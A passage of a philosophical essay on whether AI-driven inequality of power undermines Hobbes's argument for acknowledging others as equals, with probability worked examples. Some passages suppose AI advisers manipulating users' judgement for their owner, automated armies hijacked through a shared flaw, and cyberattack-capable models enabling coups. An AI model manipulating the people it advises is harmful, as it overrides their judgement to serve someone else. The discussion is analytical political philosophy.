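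This assumes that people resent being treated as inferiors more than being treated as equals. The philosopher Philip Pettit has criticised Hobbes for supposing that only superiority can satisfy people, when many just want not to be inferior. Mark's problem is less serious if Pettit is right, but if Hobbes is right, good manners can only hide it. Bejan warns that the problem may get worse in societies that value equality, because everyone expects respect while still wanting to feel above average. They may then direct their contempt at outsiders.

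### Someone who fears nobody

A person who fears nobody poses a problem for all these accounts. If Ruth is sure that none of her neighbours could ever harm her, it is unclear what reason she has to acknowledge any of them as an equal.

Ruth may be wrong about her own strength. Suppose she can test it only by fighting, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that her risk of dying in a fight is below one in a hundred. She would have to win about 300 fights in a row. If the risk were exactly one in a hundred, she would probably die before finishing the test, since her chance of surviving that many fights would be only about one in twenty.

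This is a good reason for modesty among people whose strength is hard to judge. It applies less to someone who can watch her neighbours fight, count their weapons or see that they are ill. It makes it unlikely that anyone who thinks she is secure knows that she is, but it doesn't give a motive to someone who really is secure.

Even if Ruth has nothing to fear, she may need other people. If Izukura is right that most power consists of other people's help, Ruth endangers her own position by insulting those who help her. Something similar may be true of sovereigns. *The constitution of power through recognition* (2025) finds in *De Cive* a suggestion, which Hobbes quickly disavows, that even God's power depends partly on human recognition, and applies the idea to earthly rulers. A ruler whose power consists partly in her subjects' recognition could lose that power without a military defeat.

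In a passage of the Latin *Leviathan* that Bejan quotes, Hobbes says that great citizens demand reverence because they are powerful. He asks why the common people should not receive it too, since they are many and "much more powerful". This is a prudential argument for respecting people who are individually weak.

But the only people it gives Ruth a reason to respect are those she needs or those who could act together against her. It may not cover Tom if her guards are loyal and he has no friends. And needing people's obedience doesn't always require treating them as equals, since kings have often kept their subjects' loyalty while expecting them to kneel.

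One way around the problem is to have the courts enforce equality. *A "Levelling fancy"*, a thesis on Hobbes's idea of civic equality, emphasises his eleventh law, equity, more than the ninth. On its account, equity requires judges to apply the law by the standard of natural equality. A duke who looks down on his cobbler could then still lose a lawsuit to him. This would protect the cobbler as long as the sovereign supports the judges, but the sovereign may be the person who fears nobody.

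Ruth would no longer have a reason from uncertainty if she learned how strong everyone was, or a reason from prudence if she stopped needing anyone. Neither change would remove a reason based on equal worth. Someone who agreed with Frilli could say that Ruth ought to acknowledge Tom because he is a person, however weak he is. The Latin passage about reverence gives this view a little support, since Hobbes says there that reviling a man for his low status is "iniquitous" as well as dangerous. Bejan takes these to be separate faults. Brooke could answer that iniquity is a breach of equity, another law of nature, and that Hobbes wants people to obey the laws of nature for the sake of peace.

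Even if Ruth has such a reason, it is unclear what in Hobbes's psychology would move her to act on it. Claire Finkelstein discusses a similar case in another chapter of the Lloyd volume, where she argues that a sovereign has something like a duty to follow the laws of nature, owed to himself and to God but not to his subjects. A ruler who fears God's punishment has a strong motive to fulfil that duty, but he is then no longer an example of a person who fears nobody.

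Hobbes mentions one motive that does suit people who are secure. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* he says that people who laugh a lot at others' defects usually have the fewest abilities and need the comparison to keep a good opinion of themselves. "Great minds" "help and free others from scorn" and compare themselves only with the most able. If Ruth really is as strong as she thinks, she might think humiliating Tom is beneath her.

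This explains why she might obey the eighth law, but it does less to explain why she would give him an equal share of the well, as the ninth and tenth laws require. Hobbes also didn't expect there to be many such people. In chapter 14 he describes a similar pride, which leads a person to keep promises to appear not to need to break them, and calls it "too rarely found to be presumed on".

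## Whether AI-driven inequality of power defeats the argument

In *Dangerous Science*, Mathias Risse (2020) starts from the acknowledgement reading of Hobbes and asks whether genetics or AI might undermine philosophical ideas of human equality. Hinsch and Brandtstädter (2022) published a German version of the paper in *Gefährliche Forschung?* ("Dangerous Research?").

Risse distinguishes moral equality, which human beings share because they can all reflect and cooperate, from the equality of citizens, who live under the same coercive rules and can therefore expect an equal part in making them. People may object that some of us are much cleverer, stronger or kinder than others. One answer is that everyone with the relevant capacities counts as an equal, even if some have them to a greater degree. Hobbes's argument isn't Risse's main basis for equality. He keeps it for people who remain unconvinced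 and insist that their superiority should count for more.

Risse uses "general AI" to mean machine intelligence that comes close to human performance across a broad range of tasks. In 2020 he thought it was technically far off, but he would not guess how many years it would take. He argues that such machines might have minds, and a moral status unlike that of humans or animals. People might then have to rethink how they treat animals too. But he says that none of this casts doubt on the moral equality of human beings. That seems right, since the arrival of machines with high moral status wouldn't change the moral status of humans relative to one another.

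Risse sees the threat in people who use technology to keep up with the machines. Genetic changes, drugs and devices connected to the brain could raise some people far above the rest, and most people would probably lack access. The differences might become so great that the preconditions of Hobbes's argument no longer hold. He imagines two forms of human life emerging from one species, and suggests that the only way to prevent this may be to make the technology very widely available.

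He doesn't specify which precondition would fail. Greater intelligence alone would not defeat the argument, since a poisoner can kill a genius. The argument fails when the enhanced people have nothing to fear from the others, and someone with an ordinary body could reach that position if machines guarded it well enough. In the same volume, the psychologist Nicole Krämer stresses how differently machines and people think, and the editors take her to see little reason to revise ideas of human equality. That difference hardly matters for Hobbes's argument, because a machine can protect someone without thinking like a person, just as a guard dog can keep Tom away from the well.

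### Secret attack

AI can make people stronger without making them safe. Suppose Ruth owns a hundred armed drones and Tom owns a knife. She would win any open fight, but if all the drones are patrolling the river while she sleeps, Tom can still kill her. Hobbes's argument stops applying to Ruth only if AI makes her invulnerable, or nearly so. For that she needs machines that detect and stop attackers, and machines that would win a battle may not do this.

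Surveillance is the most likely way to get that kind of safety. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that AI will make surveillance more pervasive and accurate, and suggests that an advanced state might be able to predict and suppress unrest before it puts any pressure on the government. Such a state would come closer to the ruler Hobbes imagined in *De Cive*, from whom nobody could hide their malice. But assassins are harder to predict than crowds, because a poisoner need not tell anyone about the plan, while protest organizers have to tell thousands of people.

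Surveillance also has to be almost perfect before it changes a ruler's position. Suppose that ten people a year plot to kill him, and that each has one chance in ten of succeeding if nobody detects the plot. A system that misses one plot in a hundred would reduce his risk of being killed to about 1 per cent a year. The lone strongman in the earlier example faced the same risk, which adds up to about one chance in three over forty years. If the system misses only one plot in a thousand, the ruler's risk over forty years is about 4 per cent.

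False alarms used to limit how much a government could do with a system for identifying plotters. If ten plotters live among ten million people, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 10,000 innocent suspects. Human police could hardly follow them all, but automated police might be able to.

Attackers can use the technology too. Cheap drones, for example, let people without an army strike a guarded target from a distance. Software also gives attackers a new way in, because automated guards, unlike human ones, can be switched off from another country. The ruler also remains exposed to the people who install and repair the machines and cook his food. AI may therefore reduce the threat from a man with a knife while increasing the threat from an engineer with a password.

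### Confederacy

Hobbes's weakest man can also look for allies, and the best ones would be the strongest man's guards. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, either individually or as an organisation. A ruler who replaced them with machines that did neither would have an answer to Hobbes's question of what forces the army to obey.

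Some rulers are already partly free of this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-powered states with rentier states, which depend less on taxing their citizens because they have income from sources such as oil. Such a government can neglect its taxpayers, but it still spends money to keep the military and the social elite loyal. If machines replaced the soldiers, it could spend less on military loyalty too.

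Tom could also put pressure on Ruth by refusing to dig the well. Workers still have this kind of power. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. They expect strikes to lose their force when employers can use AI instead. If a machine can dig the well, Tom's refusal no longer puts pressure on Ruth.

The number of helpers a ruler needs greatly affects his safety. Suppose each helper has one chance in 10,000 of killing him in any year. With a thousand helpers his yearly risk is nearly 10 per cent, and with ten it is 0.1 per cent. The second figure is too low, because each of ten people who jointly run a machine army can do far more damage than one guard among a thousand. Ruth would have to offer very good terms to those ten. AI would reduce the number of people she needs to treat as equals, but not to zero.

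She could do without them only if she could rely on the machines to obey her directly. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build up independent power or defy authority out of conviction, but that is a big condition. Human guards rarely all turn on a ruler at once, because they have different tempers and loyalties. A thousand copies of one program have the same flaws, so somebody who finds the right flaw may take over the entire army.

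Fear of other states may lead governments to automate anyway. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that keeps relying on humans for its defence or economy could fall behind countries that give more power to AI. This resembles what Hobbes calls anticipation, since each state arms itself for fear that the others won't hold back. If so, rough equality between states could help produce extreme inequality between each government and its subjects.

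People who want to bring down a government may need fewer helpers too. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that other companies' models, and eventually models anyone can download, will catch up with the strong cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. A small group with little technical skill could then attack important digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment, so it would take fewer people to cause political disruption.

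Rulers and rebels can both need fewer people, because wrecking a government takes much less than running one. The ninth law depends on the ability to wreck, since Tom only has to be able to foul the well, not take it. But the harm has to reach Ruth. If he shuts down a power station and she has her own generator, he has ruined the neighbours and given her no reason to offer him anything.

How much rulers can do without human helpers also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like the one in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machine armies still needed human technicians and commanders, rulers would still depend on those people.

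Kulveit and colleagues don't expect a human being to hold the most power. They describe politicians coming to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Voters and politicians both lose influence without anyone planning it, and in the worst case people cannot secure even basic necessities. Human beings might then be nearly equal because none of them could do much, which is similar to how Izukura thought people were equal in the war of all against all. They could not escape this condition as Hobbes proposed unless the machines were able to make covenants and had some reason to make one. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) tests AI governance against Hobbes and four other theorists, but it treats AI systems as channels of political power and leaves the idea of AI as a party to the contract to future work.

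### Prudence

Hobbes based equal prudence on a link between how long people have lived and how much experience they can draw on, and AI weakens that link. More than a billion people use AI, and a sixteen-year-old boy can now get advice based on many more cases than a sixty-year-old farmer has seen. If Hobbes really preferred an old woman who had sat at many sickbeds to a learned physician, he might have been glad that everybody can get something like her advice for free.

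But advice makes people equal only if it is equally good. Suppose a strong chess player and a weak one both play whatever the same program recommends. Their results will be the same on average. Now give one of them a better program. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate ability, a player who is *D* points ahead can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If the weak player's program is rated 400 points higher than the strong player's, the weak player can expect about 91 per cent of the points. The result depends on who has the better program, not on the players' own abilities. Wide use of AI could therefore narrow the differences between ordinary people while putting all of them far behind whoever owns the best system.

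The owner might also control what the others hear. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people getting their news, analysis and companionship from AI, and warn that manipulation could reliably override their judgement. If Ruth supplies Tom's AI adviser, she could have it tell him that resistance is hopeless, or that a man like him should want only a small share of the water. If the adviser persuades him to accept a lower place, Ruth loses her reason to treat him as an equal, even though he could still hurt her with his knife.

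AI also makes it harder to defend Hobbes's decision to set science aside as too rare to matter. If people can buy scientific skill and use it to design weapons or defences, it will probably matter more in a conflict than prudence, which Hobbes did count. But this alone does not end mutual vulnerability. Even if Ruth is much wiser than Tom, she is safe from him only if her wisdom lets her foresee what he will do, and he may not know that himself until the night he acts.

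### How much safety is enough

AI protection might make the daily risk of death far smaller than the one in ten that Hoekstra imagined for Alpha. If the risk is a constant *p*, the chance of surviving *n* days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to one half after about (ln 2)/*p*, or 0.693/*p*, days.

| Risk of violent death each day | Time until death is as likely as survival | Chance of surviving forty years |
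|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About a week | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 days | Less than one in two million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 years | 23% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 190 years | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,900 years | 98.5% |

If a person's risk of being killed is one in a thousand each day, she will more likely than not be killed within two years, so she has a strong reason to want a government. If the daily risk is one in a million, she will almost certainly die of something else, so the danger gives her much less reason to want one.

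Whether she should still want a government depends on how safe it would make her. In the earlier example, a subject's risk of dying by violence was 0.1 per cent a year. Her daily risk of one in a million amounts to about 0.04 per cent a year, so she would be nearly three times as likely to die by violence if she gave up her machines and relied on that government. But in the most peaceful countries, about one person in 100,000, or fewer, dies by homicide each year, and her risk under private protection is more than thirty times higher than that. Even a very well-guarded person may therefore be safer in a well-run commonwealth.

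Equal terms are different because Ruth would have to give up some of her water. Suppose she would give up half the water from the well every year, and she counts her own death as a loss of 100 years' water. If her yearly risk of violent death is *d* outside the commonwealth and *g* inside it, joining saves her an average of 100(*d* − *g*) years' water per year, but she gives up half a year's water. She should join on equal terms only if *d* − *g* is more than 0.005. If *g* is 0.001, her risk outside has to be above 0.6 per cent a year.

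At exactly 0.6 per cent a year, Ruth would still have about one chance in five of dying by violence over forty years. So she can have no prudent reason to accept equality even when she is far from invulnerable. If a better government cut her risk inside to one in 100,000 a year, the limit would fall only from 0.6 to about 0.5 per cent.

Below the limit, she may still want a commonwealth, but only one that favours her. If her risk outside is 0.3 per cent a year and the government would reduce it to 0.1 per cent, that protection is worth a fifth of the water to her, but not half. She stops wanting a commonwealth for her safety only when her own machines protect her as well as the government would, and even then she might want one for trade or company.

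Ruth would find it hard to learn that she was so safe. To be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that her daily risk was below one in a million, she would have to live through about three million days, or 8,200 years. She could test her defences by simulating attacks, but only attacks that somebody had thought of. Her enemies would also be getting better programs, so an estimate that was right last year might be wrong now.

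### The minimal factual condition in late 2026

By December 2026, AI had not produced an inequality between people that was overwhelming, widespread and manifest, the three features Hoekstra names in Lloyd's volume.

AI has made some governments and companies much stronger, but not overwhelmingly so, because every ruler still depends on human soldiers, officials and bodyguards. The scenarios in Risse and in Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen and are not evidence that AI has already made anyone invulnerable to everyone else.

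Whether an AI-driven inequality is widespread depends on what one counts. Over a billion people can ask a program for advice, but very few could direct a machine army if one existed. Those few could be enough to defeat the argument, as could the one unbeatable giant among a thousand people.

The effects of Risse's remedy of wide access would therefore depend on what people gained access to. If everyone had near-perfect protection, they would be like Ruth and Tom on opposite banks of a river that neither can cross. They would be equal, but most of the danger would be gone, and with it Hobbes's reason for wanting a government. If everyone had better weapons, they would all be in more danger, and Hobbes's argument would be stronger. Risse also recommends an agreement on general AI modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that no country stops developing it while others carry on.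 That treaty lets five states keep weapons the other members have renounced, so a close copy would help to keep the peace between states by making one of their inequalities permanent.

AI may also make inequalities more obvious. Another contributor to Hinsch and Brandtstädter's volume, the theologian Christoph Markschies, argues that genome sequencing and machine learning let people put numbers on inequalities they had only vaguely sensed. He asks whether this measuring will make them less ready to count one another as equals. He thinks they need not worry as long as scholars also check such data critically and look for what people have in common. A follower of Hobbes has a further reason to worry, because a reliable forecast of who would win a fight might persuade the weaker side to give up beforehand. Nobody in Hobbes's day had forecasts like this, so he could say that only battle reveals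 who is stronger. Such forecasts are still hard to make, partly because armies and companies can keep their best systems secret.

Hoekstra's condition also mentions only natural inequalities, and machines are not natural. But the condition excludes a king's power over his footman because that power would disappear if his government fell. A machine army that kept obeying its owner after the government fell would, for Hobbes's purposes, be as much her own strength as Tom's knife is his. It would be less her own if other people still had to supply the electricity and spare parts, because much of her power would then disappear along with the society that supplied them.

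### What would be left on each reading

How AI-driven inequality of power affects Hobbes's argument depends on how one reads the argument and on whether AI only makes some people stronger or makes someone practically invulnerable to others.

| Reading | Some people become much stronger | Someone becomes practically invulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Equality of ability fails, but mutual vulnerability still supports the argument | The argument fails for that person |
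| Stipulation | The argument is unaffected | The reasoning is still valid, but the warning to real people fails |
| Acknowledgement | The duty remains while equal terms are worth their cost | The duty lapses for that person and remains among everyone else |
| Recognition | The duty remains | The duty remains, but that person may have no motive to obey it |

On the factual reading, whether AI refutes Hobbes depends on which fact he needed. If he needed equality of ability, AI might well make his premise false, but it was already false in 1651, when some people owned well-garrisoned castles. If he needed only mutual vulnerability, as Gauthier and Kavka thought, his argument holds until someone becomes practically invulnerable. That person could then impose a peace on everyone else, and they might be glad of it. But they would be in a worse position than the captive in *Leviathan*, who gets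 his life and the liberty of his body because he is more useful working than in chains, since someone whose machines do all the work doesn't need to offer captives that bargain.

On the stipulation reading, AI threatens only Hobbes's warning about what would follow if his readers' government fell. If a person with a loyal machine army were waiting to take over, a war of all against all would no longer be the most likely result, so his readers would have less reason to fear anarchy and more reason to fear that person.

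The acknowledgement reading fits late 2026 best, because it does not require people to be equal in ability. Growing differences may even make the ninth law more important, since they give the strong more to be proud of and the weak more slights to resent. But the duty can lapse well before anyone is invulnerable. In the example, Ruth lost her reason for equal terms when her yearly risk fell to 0.6 per cent. A defender of Hoekstra could appeal to the presumption of equality, since Ruth will rarely know her risk that precisely, but the presumption holds only while a mistake would be worse for her than losing the water. Everyone she cannot protect or replace would still owe the duty to one another, for the reasons Hobbes gave.

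On the recognition reading, Ruth owes Tom acknowledgement however safe she is, which is close to Risse's view of moral equality. But Risse used Hobbes's argument from peace to answer people who insist that their superiority should count. If that argument no longer applies to them, an appeal to equal worth only repeats what they have already rejected. The appeal can still give other people a reason to stop anyone from becoming invulnerable. Tom also has a prudential reason to do this, and he has to act on it while Ruth still needs his agreement.
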